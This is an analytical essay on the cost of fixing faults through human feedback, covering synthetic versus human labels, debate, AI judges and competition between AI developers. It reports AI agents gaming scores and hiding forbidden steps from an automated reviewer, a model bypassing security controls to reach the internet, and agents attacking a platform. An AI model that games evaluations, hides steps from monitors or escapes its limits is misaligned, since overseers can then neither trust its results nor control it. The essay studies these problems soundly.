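The figures for chatbot answers and summaries come from Banerjee and colleagues, and their AI prices include the cost of writing the text as well as judging it. Judging made up almost 99% of the cost for chatbot answers, because the AI judge compared each pair 32 times and the majority vote was used. With one vote per pair, the price would have been about a twentieth of a cent. Repeating the vote removes only random errors, as it does with human raters.

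Once labels cost so little, the cost of training starts to matter. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, report that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a chip that rents for $1.75 an hour. They put the cost at $0.00001 per example, but $1.75 divided by 10,000 is $0.000175, so their figure seems to be a miscalculation. Their conclusion that labels cost more than training still holds. GPT-4o labels cost them $0.0011 each, about six times the cost of training on an example, and a human label at $0.67 costs about 3,800 times as much. But training would cost more than the AI labels for a model that needs ten times as much computing per example.

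A developer can also save money without replacing any raters. Raghavendra and colleagues compared different mixtures of example answers and preference labels. On three of their four tasks, training on 5,000 items, a quarter of them example answers, worked about as well as training on 20,000 items, three-quarters of them example answers. If both kinds of data cost the same per item, the smaller set costs 75% less.

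### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI labels at equal budgets, whereas earlier comparisons usually used equal numbers of examples. They trained three small open models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to hold helpful conversations and to summarise forum posts, with budgets from $100 to $1,000. For the synthetic data, one AI model wrote the conversations or posts with two candidate answers each, and a larger model chose the better answer. For conversations, $400 bought about 39,000 synthetic examples but only 307 human ones. That is hardly enough human data to train on, so the researchers added a $13,000 budget, which bought 10,000 human examples.

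Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then trained on the comparisons through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. Its score was the share of 2,048 test cases in which a separate AI judge rated its answer above a reference answer.

Synthetic data produced most of its gains within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Olmo's conversation score fell from 88% to 79% when the synthetic budget rose to $1,000. Human data did no better than synthetic data at any budget where the researchers tried both. With $13,000 of human data, Llama and Qwen beat their best synthetic results on conversation, but Olmo did not. Human data never matched the best synthetic results on summaries, where Llama's best score was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Qwen's summary score fell from 41% before training to 20% with $300 of human data,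 then rose to 52% with $13,000.

The assumed price of human labels affects how large this advantage looks. The pattern held for prices between $1.00 and $1.60. But at the $0.083 per example that Hakimi and colleagues paid, 10,000 human examples would cost $830, less than the largest synthetic budget, instead of $13,000. That price is probably too low for comparing whole conversations, which takes longer than classifying a comment.

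Quantity doesn't explain the whole advantage of synthetic data either. For summaries, $400 buys about 20,000 synthetic examples, only twice as many as the human examples that cost $13,000. The two kinds of data also contained different conversations and answers, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of label quality. One source of human data, for example, used votes on Reddit comments to infer preferences. Training on it made all three models worse at conversation, perhaps because voters rewarded jokes and the comments didn't resemble an assistant's answers.

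Mixing the two kinds of data didn't help either. When the researchers split $13,000 between the two, with 95–99% going to human data, the result was almost always worse than using the better source alone. But they chose the human examples without regard to difficulty, so the study doesn't rule out that a company might do better by sending experts only the questions its AI judge gets wrong.

The study is good evidence that a developer with a few hundred dollars should start with synthetic data for ordinary conversation and summaries. It does not show that AI labels catch errors people miss, because an AI judge also did the scoring. If the labelling AI and the scoring AI both preferred a confident wrong answer, training on that preference would raise the score. Two of the researchers checked the scoring by judging 50 comparisons for each task. The AI judge agreed with each of them 66–78% of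 the time, while the two agreed with each other on 80% of the conversations and 60% of the summaries. This agreement is reasonable for ordinary preferences, but it doesn't show whether the judge can spot an error such as a wrong dose.

### AI labels tested against people's

Donhauser and colleagues tested their results against expert labels instead of using an AI judge. Crowd workers, students, an AI model and an expert each labelled the same 1,000 German sentences. In the easier task, they chose what a sentence was about, such as food or service, and whether it was positive. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words that named what was being reviewed. The table gives the results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on each set of labels. The score penalises both missed and wrong labels, and 100 is perfect.

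| Task | Crowd | Students | AI model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Harder | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

On the easier task, it hardly mattered who did the labelling, so a company would waste money by hiring experts. On the harder one, the expert's labels were clearly better for this model and for two of the other three. Part of that advantage may come from conventions the expert shared with the experts who wrote the test answers. The expert also corrected existing labels, which is much cheaper than labelling from scratch.

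The AI model was also far more consistent than accurate. On the harder task, its five runs had an agreement score of 90, compared with 51 for students and 32 for crowd workers. Yet the students' labels produced a better Llama model. A company that chose labels by agreement would have picked the AI model's, even though the expert's were more useful.

In the TikTok study, three of four small classifiers did better when trained on AI labels than on crowd workers' labels, even when tested against human judgments. Hakimi and colleagues trained each classifier on either 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, or about 24,800 AI labels, which cost $28. They tested the classifiers against the majority view of three to six crowd workers. For one of the three that improved, the score rose from 0.73 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and it reached 0.76 with just 3,800 AI labels, which cost about $4. Each human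 training label came from a single worker, so random error probably explains some of the human labels' disadvantage.

Collecting more AI labels could not fix their errors on comments about border control. GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 both flagged far too many of these comments as hostile. Across the four versions that the researchers tried, the share marked hostile was 45 to 63 percentage points higher in the AI labels than in the human ones. There were so few of these comments that the errors barely affected the overall score, but a site that moderates political debate could end up removing many legitimate comments about immigration policy.

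Classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. Many companies plan to save money by having people review only the cases a model is uncertain about, and those reviewers would see fewer of the errors made by classifiers trained on AI labels.

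### Making a short judgement as good as a long one

A company can keep its human raters and save them time with AI-written critiques, in which a model lists possible errors in an answer for the rater to check. A doctor rating a long reply doesn't have to search it for a wrong dose if the critique points to the fourth paragraph and gives the published maximum dose. In Xing's terms, the critique raises the attention multiplier β.

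In the experiment with planted flaws, critiques raised the share of flaws that readers found from 27% to 45%. At those rates, ruling out a one-in-a-million failure would take about 6.7 million checks instead of 11 million. If each check takes equally long, this saves 40%, which is useful but much too little to make the $300 million audit cheap.

Splitting a question in two can also help. When Hakimi and colleagues asked people in a pilot whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, agreement among the answers was only slightly better than chance (0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then asked separately whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, though the figures come from different measures, so the exact gain is uncertain. The change cost almost nothing and also brought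 GPT-5.2's labels closer to people's on most topics.

Debate takes the same idea much further. Suppose model A concludes that a client can safely sign a 1,000-clause contract. It writes out its argument clause by clause, and model B earns a reward for finding a mistake. Model B names one clause, and a lawyer judges only that clause. If each clause takes $10 of the lawyer's time, a full check costs $10,000 and the debate costs $10. Doubling the contract's length doubles the cost of the full check but not of the debate.

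Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove a version of this claim in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They treat the task as a computation of T steps, some of which need a human judgement. If people always judge a given step the same way, the number of steps a person has to judge stays constant as T grows. The honest model's work grows as T × log T, slightly faster than the task itself. An earlier theory of debate could require exponentially more work from the honest model, so a dishonest model might have won because the honest one could not finish defending the true answer in time.

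The paper also covers steps that people may judge differently. In one example, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, model A might estimate that 75% of raters would see a serious flaw in a study. If B disputes this, the company asks raters, and A wins if the true share is close enough to 75%.

How precise the estimates must be depends on a number K. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the chance of reaching a given conclusion changes by less than K points. A larger K requires more precise estimates, so the number of human judgements needed grows with K². Suppose an error of ten percentage points is acceptable when K is 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 184 crowd ratings are enough to settle a disputed step, and they cost $240. If K is 10, the company needs about 18,400 ratings, which cost $24,000.

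The published protocol requires far more judgements of the disputed step: 192 × d² × log(100), where d is 150 × K rounded up. Even for K = 1, that is about 20 million judgements, or $26 million at the crowd price. The constants are probably better suited to the proof than to practice, but they show that a "constant" amount of human effort can still be expensive. In the worst case, K grows as fast as T, and judging every step would cost less than the debate. The protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T.

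It also requires an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. Debate could therefore make a fault cheap to fix if cost is the only obstacle, but it can't help raters judge a treatment whose effects no doctor can predict from the design. If an argument can be too long for people ever to check, a dishonest model may be able to produce one that would take an honest model exponentially long to refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not solve this "obfuscated argument problem". They also assume that both models can predict human judgements very accurately, and that raters are reliable about single steps. If most raters wrongly approve the clause that B names, A wins with a bad argument.

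### When AI systems search for the fix

AI may also make fixes cheaper to find. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this task to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, invented claims and social bias, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score on three to five benchmarks. It then used its own results and the other agents' to propose another method. The rules barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on benchmark data.

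For each fault, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. However, when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. The 28 researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

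Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct contest. The researchers could not test and revise their proposals, whereas the agents could try again after every result. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical random error of three points, the top one would score about eight points too high. The results on the unseen benchmark reduce the concern that the methods only appeared to work by luck, but not the concern that luck inflated their lead over the human proposals.

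The biggest limit is that the ten faults were, in the title's words, "well-characterized". Public benchmarks already existed for all of them, so the agents had a measure of success. The medical company would first have to build such tests. If it needed three benchmarks of 1,000 cases each, written by experts at $100 a case, they would cost $300,000, about 300 times the agents' bill. Automated research would reduce the cost of using the tests, but the company would still need experts to write them.

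Monitoring also found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs, or about 38, which the researchers excluded. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid forbidden steps from the automated reviewer that approved their code. That reviewer also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have missed any trick that the model tends to overlook.

### When the AI judge shares the fault

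If a company replaces human raters with an AI judge, it no longer pays raters for each judgement, but it has to know whether it can trust the judge. That is especially difficult to know if the judge and the assistant run on the same model. If the assistant recommends a dangerous combination of medicines because of an error in its training data, a judge with the same training will probably approve the recommendation.

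Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make a similar argument about using AI agents for safety research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where people don't look. AI models may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Models that share training data or weights are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a thousand agreeing results may provide little more evidence than one.

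Suppose an AI judge misses 10% of dangerous answers. If ten judges made their mistakes independently, all ten would miss only one dangerous answer in ten billion. But if half of each judge's misses come from a weakness all ten share, all ten will miss at least 5% of dangerous answers. Using judges from different companies may help, but they can still share errors, as when GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 both flagged too many comments about border control.

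Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate solves this problem, because existing versions have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related. Their argument is strongest for questions such as whether a future AI system will be safe, where it would be unsafe to wait for a mistake to appear. It is weaker for drug doses, because a company can check the judge's verdicts against published limits.

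People share faults too, so shared faults count against AI judges only if theirs are worse or harder to find. Most of the crowd preferred the warm but unhelpful reply about the baby's cough, and an AI judge that looked for warning signs would have done better. A company can also use AI judges and human readers together. If the AI judge misses 10% of flaws and the readers miss 73%, only 7.3% get past both, provided their misses are unrelated.

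The start-up could test its AI judge before relying on it. Suppose it pays experts $30,000 to confirm that 300 answers are dangerous, and the judge flags all of them. By the rule of three, the start-up can be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than 1% of dangerous answers *of this kind*. It then pays about $30,000 for the judge to check 3 million ordinary answers. If the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000, experts have to review about 3,000 more answers, which costs $300,000. The whole audit costs about $360,000 instead of $300 million, so a company with $100 million in yearly revenue could easily afford it.

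This saving depends on whether the 300 test answers resemble the dangerous answers the assistant actually gives. Those failures are too rare to collect at random, so doctors would have to write them or provoke them. If the assistant gives a kind of dangerous advice that nobody thought to include, the judge might approve it every time. Experts could look for unknown kinds by checking 3,000 randomly chosen answers themselves, for another $300,000. But if they found none, they would rule out only a rate above one in 1,000. For the one-in-a-million guarantee, the hospital group would have to trust the judge to detect kinds of failure it has never been tested on.

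### Whether the result is still RLHF

Under the 2023 survey's definition, a method is RLHF only if it collects human feedback, fits a reward model to it and optimises the AI against that model. Showing raters an AI-written critique doesn't change this, because they still choose the better answer. Debate is also RLHF if the developer fits a reward model to the raters' verdicts, but not if the developer uses each verdict directly as the reward for the debating models, since there is then no reward model.

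Replacing the raters with an AI judge removes the human feedback, even if people wrote the judge's instructions. Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic training was outside the definition for this reason and because DPO has no reward model. The automated researchers could use any training method their rules allowed, so a fix they find may not involve RLHF. C_any, the least cost by any method, can then fall while C_RLHF stays the same.

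RLHF differs little from AI feedback, however, because a reward model is also an AI judge that rates answers human raters never read. Suppose a company pays $1 million for 10,000 expert labels, trains a large language model to predict them and uses it to score a million new answers. If the company calls this model a reward model and optimises the assistant against its scores, the method is RLHF. If it uses the same model to produce a million preference labels and trains the assistant on those, many researchers would call it AI feedback, though the expert labels cost the same.

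## Whether competition puts costly fixes out of reach

A developer that can afford a fix may still fear that a rival will skip it and get ahead. If every developer reasons this way, a fault that costs a lot to fix may last as long as one that nobody can fix. The argument has four premises:

1. The fix costs money or delay.
2. A developer that pays for it loses ground to one that doesn't.
3. Nothing makes all developers pay.
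4. The cost will not fall in time.

The conclusion is that developers will not use the fix, so everyone should plan as if it were impossible. This combines a prediction about developers with advice to everyone else, and the advice could be bad even if the prediction is right.

### Whether paying means losing ground

A cost-bound fault is by definition expensive to fix, but how much competition discourages the fix depends on its cost minus whatever it earns. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, lists what careful development costs a company. The company has to pay for data, testing and research, may have to limit what its product does, and may lose the advantage of being first. In return, it can attract customers who want a safer product, and avoid lawsuits, a bad reputation and heavier regulation.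 Feedback can also make the product better, as it did with InstructGPT.

Customers can reward only what they can see, however. Askell and colleagues argue that most buyers can't judge how safe a complex AI system is, just as they can't judge aviation software. A patient can tell that a medical assistant is friendly, but not whether doctors or crowd workers rated its answers. But the hospital group in the earlier example won't buy the assistant without an audit, so a developer that skips the audit loses the contract to one that pays for one.

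Customers sometimes prefer the product with the fault. The users who tried ChatGPT's flattering update in 2025 liked it. A developer that removes flattery may lose users who enjoy it, even if removing it costs nothing, and cheaper labels would not solve that problem.

The argument also assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues accept that it may not be, because a later company can learn from the first one's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer. They cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first, and say their own paper analyzes more pessimistic scenarios.

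For the largest developers, the premise that competition puts costly fixes out of reach is more convincing when a fix takes time than when it only costs money. In the audit example, a year's delay cost far more than the audit itself.

### A game for two developers

Suppose companies X and Y both sell medical assistants and have to decide whether to pay for a fix. The table gives their profits in hundreds of millions of dollars, with X's profit first.

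| | Y pays | Y skips |
|---|---|---|
| **X pays** | 8, 8 | 1, 11 |
| **X skips** | 11, 1 | 4, 4 |

If Y pays for the fix, X earns 11 by skipping it and 8 by paying. If Y skips, X earns 4 by skipping and 1 by paying. Whatever Y does, X earns 3 more by skipping, and the same is true for Y. So both skip and earn 4 each, although each would earn 8 if both paid. Each company that skips costs the other 7, perhaps because customers move to whichever product comes out sooner, or stop trusting medical assistants after hearing about their mistakes.

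Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 4, or $400 million, on any company that skips the fix. If Y pays, X earns 7 by skipping and 8 by paying. If Y skips, X earns nothing by skipping and 1 by paying. Both companies now pay for the fix, although its cost hasn't changed. Any fine above 3 would work if the regulator caught every company that skipped. If it caught only half of them, the fine would have to be above 6.

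Trust alone would not solve the problem. Let p be the probability, in X's view, that Y will pay. By the rule that Askell and colleagues use, X should pay if its expected profit from paying is higher:

8p + 1(1 − p) > 11p + 4(1 − p)

The left side equals 1 + 7p and the right side equals 4 + 7p, so X should skip even if Y is certain to pay.

X's trust in Y matters if customers punish a company for being the only one to skip the audit. Suppose hospitals take $400 million of business away from X when only Y has an audit, but stay with X when neither company has one because they have no better option. Skipping alone then earns X $700 million instead of $1.1 billion. If p is the probability that Y pays for an audit, X should pay when 1 + 7p > 4 + 3p (in hundreds of millions of dollars), which means p must be above 75%. A credible public commitment by Y could therefore change X's decision, for example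 by raising X's confidence in Y from 50% to 90%.

Developers also compete over many releases, which makes cooperation easier. With the payoffs in the original table, each company could pay as long as the other has always paid, and skip forever once the other has skipped. If X skipped, it would then gain 3 on the current release and lose 4 on every later one. Paying is better for X if it values the profit from each release at least 3/7, or 43%, as much as the profit from the one before.

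This depends on Y noticing. If Y takes four releases to notice, X gains 3 on each, and the threshold rises from 43% to 81%. Outsiders can't easily see who rated a company's training data, so a company that replaced its doctors with crowd workers might keep the advantage for a long time. Askell and colleagues add that a company may fall below an agreed standard without meaning to, and that if the agreement is vague, rivals may be unable to tell.

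### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more dangerous competition, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can win by being less careful. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

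Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. However, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds x to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

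s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, the team takes every precaution. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, s is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do.

The next table shows the chance of disaster in races with μ = 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. The chance depends on what the teams know about capabilities.

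| Teams | Enmity | They know nothing | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity (e) increase the danger here. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of teams' capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the next team. To overtake a leader with safety s, that team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which is worth doing only if s − Δ is more than (1 − e) × s, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore be as careful as s = Δ/e without losing. If e is 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1.

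The model fits human feedback only loosely. In the model, a disaster wipes out everything the winner gained, while a real company whose assistant gives a wrong dose may lose only some customers. The patients suffer most of the harm, so a real company may have even less reason to be careful. But real companies rarely lose everything by coming second. The result also depends heavily on the parameter μ, which is high when skimping on safety gives a team little advantage. Skipping a fix that costs 0.9% of a developer's spending probably gives the developer little advantage unless the fix also takes a long time. If μ is at least e × n and the teams know nothing about capabilities, every team in the model takes full precautions.

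Askell and colleagues draw on the race model but ask why other industries don't behave this way. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't compete by abandoning safety tests. The most plausible explanation, in their view, is that regulation, liability, industry rules and customers have raised the minimum standard. They list five conditions that help companies cooperate, each of which corresponds to a number in the two-company game:

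- **High trust:** each company expects the other to pay (a high p).
- **Shared upside:** both do well if both pay (the 8).
- **Low exposure:** a company that pays alone doesn't lose much (the 1).
- **Low advantage:** a company that skips alone doesn't gain much (the 11).
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both skip (the 4).

Armstrong and colleagues find that risk increases when the teams in a race learn how capable their rivals are. Askell and colleagues want companies to be more transparent about their intentions and how careful they are being, which builds trust. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because a developer could publish the results of its audit without revealing how good its next model will be.

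### Evidence that competition discourages fixes

OpenAI appears to have rejected a fix when it released the flattering ChatGPT update despite its expert testers' doubts. According to OpenAI, its formal test results had generally looked good, but none of its pre-release checks tracked flattery. The company also launched five major updates in about a year.

OpenAI does not mention competition in its account, and waiting would probably have done little harm because the previous version was still available. Pressure to keep improving the product may have influenced the decision anyway, and a company might not admit this in public. On the published facts, though, OpenAI misjudged the evidence it had rather than refusing to gather better evidence. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trial results look good, which means accepting some delays.

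Anthropic, by contrast, gave competition as a reason for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for preventing AI catastrophes. The first version, from 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

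People disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum discussion of the change, one participant quotes an earlier description of such commitments, under which a developer would delay "if needed" to get its safeguards ready. The participant thinks it would be odd to assume an exception for cases where rivals don't delay, but concedes that the description also discusses escape clauses and relies mainly on government policy.

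Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the highest safeguards would be very hard for a single company to provide. The last reason mixes cost with impossibility. Anthropic's example is a security standard meant to stop the most capable government hackers, and the research organisation RAND describes meeting that standard as "currently not possible".

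The policy change shows that a leading developer expects competition to put some safeguards out of reach, but not that this has already happened. Anthropic writes that it introduced its previous level of safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, on its own and "at reasonable costs". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, so one company's spending may have encouraged the others. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a future in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, and says that this situation "has not yet arisen".

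An appendix explains how Anthropic's behaviour will depend on its rivals:

- **If Anthropic has a clear lead** with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant.
- **If all its close rivals have strong safeguards**, it will match them, and delay if necessary.
- **If one rival adopts a much better safeguard** that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

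The first commitment resembles the leader in the race model, whose safety grows with its lead. The second is a promise to cooperate if others do. The third means that, by paying for a safeguard first, one developer can change what another considers affordable. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

### Evidence that developers will accept delay

OpenAI delayed work on its models several times in 2026 after safety problems. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The month before, its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of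 them bypassed security controls and reached the internet. OpenAI said this pause hurt it competitively. Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions show that a developer can stop and survive, but each followed an attack, a breach or a failed test. After an event like that, carrying on is expensive too, because it may lead to investigations, lawsuits and lost customers. In the two-company game, the incident has the same effect as the regulator's fine. But a company has to pay routine costs, such as doctors' fees for rating answers, before anything has gone wrong, and nobody outside will notice if it doesn't. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that developers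 will pay for careful feedback when there has been no incident.

Better evidence came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Business Standard also reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

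Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees will follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for part of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the pause if progress on security was too slow.

In the earlier example, a new version raised a large developer's yearly revenue by 5%, or about $4 billion. If the same were true here and the release slipped by the full six weeks, Anthropic would lose roughly $470 million in revenue, more than the $300 million audit would cost. The real loss may be much smaller because the smaller projects continue. Still, a company that chooses a delay like this cannot easily claim that competition makes such an audit impossible. A smaller developer might have a better case,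 since Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion from investors less than two weeks earlier.

### What could make every developer pay

If a law required the fix, no developer could gain an advantage by skipping it. Existing laws require much less. As Anthropic notes, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Publishing a plan makes it easier to see when a company breaks its commitments, but doesn't determine how much the company must commit to.

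Audits under an Illinois law start in 2028. If auditors only check whether a company follows its own plan, the law will have the same weakness. The audits will also come too late for patients who use an assistant in 2026 or 2027, unless developers prepare early.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its commitments include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. A company that breaks them may damage its reputation, but it doesn't have to pay a fine.

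Askell and colleagues compare two earlier attempts at self-regulation in the United States. The nuclear industry set up an institute that inspects power plants and spreads good practice. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, is generally considered less successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and punish companies. This suggests that the accord would work better with a regulator behind it.

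The companies also cooperate directly. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that, by mid-September, OpenAI had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. This could increase trust, though as the game showed, trust helps only if skipping the fix alone is already unattractive. Competition law may limit what rivals can agree to, because it prohibits collusion that harms customers. Askell and colleagues reply that companies can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on everything else.

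Both Anthropic and OpenAI now want common rules. Amodei argues that only a law can make every company comply, according to UA.News. He proposes that companies assess risks before training a model and again before releasing it, that government agencies or licensed organisations test the models, and that independent experts work inside the companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a starting point for shared safety standards, partly to stop faster competitors from gaining an advantage over companies that take more time to test and secure their models. OpenAI's leaders are in effect conceding that careful developers can lose ground, but not that the loss is unavoidable.

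These proposals mainly address severe dangers. Amodei's tests would focus on biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security, and Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks. None of these measures, as described, sets a standard for human feedback, such as who should rate medical answers or how accurate the raters must be. An assistant that sometimes recommends the wrong dose of a common medicine could satisfy them all.

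New safety rules could even reduce spending on feedback. The company in the earlier example has $1 million to spend and four faults that each cost $400,000 to fix. If a law requires it to fix two of them, the remaining $200,000 isn't enough to fix either of the others. Without the law, it could choose which two to fix.

The hospital group may have more influence over feedback than any of these agreements. If most hospitals demand fewer than one dangerous answer in a million conversations, a company that skips the work can't sell to them. The hospitals don't have to specify how many doctors the company hires, and the company could use an AI judge or a program that calculates doses if the evidence is good enough. But patients who download an assistant themselves have no such bargaining power, so the hospitals' requirement would probably protect them only if they use the same model as the hospitals.

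Falling prices could also weaken the argument, even if the companies reach no agreement. If the gain of 3 in the two-company game comes entirely from the $300 million saved by skipping the audit, an AI judge that cuts the audit's price to $360,000 removes almost all of that gain. Skipping the audit would then be a mistake if it lost the company even one hospital contract. This won't happen in time for every fault, since an AI judge may miss kinds of failure that nobody has tested it on, and cheaper labels don't shorten a 90-day wait.

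### Will not and cannot

Even if every premise is true and developers never pay for a particular fix, it doesn't follow that they can't. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, a summary of his book on political philosophy, points out that he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he never will. *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund, 2011) proposes that a person can do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By this test, a developer with Anthropic's revenue can pay for a $300 million audit, but the start-up with $100 million a year can't unless others help.

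The large developer might answer that it could never bring itself to spend the money while its rivals don't. Estlund imagines a man called Bill who is too selfish to stop dumping his rubbish. His selfishness doesn't excuse him, and it wouldn't excuse him even if everyone in the world made the same plea. By the same reasoning, a developer isn't excused merely because the whole industry skips the fix. People who call the unpaid cost a "fundamental limitation" of RLHF risk giving the developer that excuse, because the phrase makes a company's decision sound like a property of the method.

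Competition can be a better excuse than selfishness, however, if one party paying for a fix alone would achieve nothing. Estlund describes two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound. Both are going golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't operate alone, because the patient would die in agony without stitches, and Patch has nothing to stitch unless Slice operates. Neither seems to have broken a duty of his own, yet most people feel that the patient has been wronged. Estlund calls this a *plural requirement*. Both doctors' parts ought to happen, and each doctor must do his part if the other does, but neither has a duty to act alone.

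Anthropic's case against pausing alone has a similar structure. The risk of catastrophe depends on all developers, and the company argues that the world could become less safe if only the careful ones stopped. The risk of bad medical advice is different because it depends mostly on the company giving the advice. If one developer pays doctors to rate its assistant's answers, its own patients get better advice whether or not rivals do the same. That developer resembles Bill more than Slice, unless it lost so many customers by paying the doctors that hardly any patients benefited.

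Estlund thinks planners should take into account how people will behave. In an example he takes from other philosophers, Professor Procrastinate ought to accept a book review and write it. But he would never write it, so he arguably ought not to accept. An editor who knows this should ask someone else. Likewise, a hospital group that expects no developer to pay for the audit should have a doctor check the assistant's advice, just as it would if the audit were impossible. The developer can't reason this way about itself, because it decides whether the audit happens.

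A regulator would be wrong to treat a fix as impossible because companies don't pay for it. No fine could enable raters to judge a treatment whose effects no doctor can predict from its design, but a $400 million fine was enough to make both companies in the game pay for the fix. If regulators accept that competition has put the fix out of reach, they have no reason to impose the fine, and developers will keep skipping the fix. Askell and colleagues warn of a similar effect. They assume for the sake of analysis that companies care only about profit, but they don't believe this, and they note that treating companies as if it were true can help make it true.
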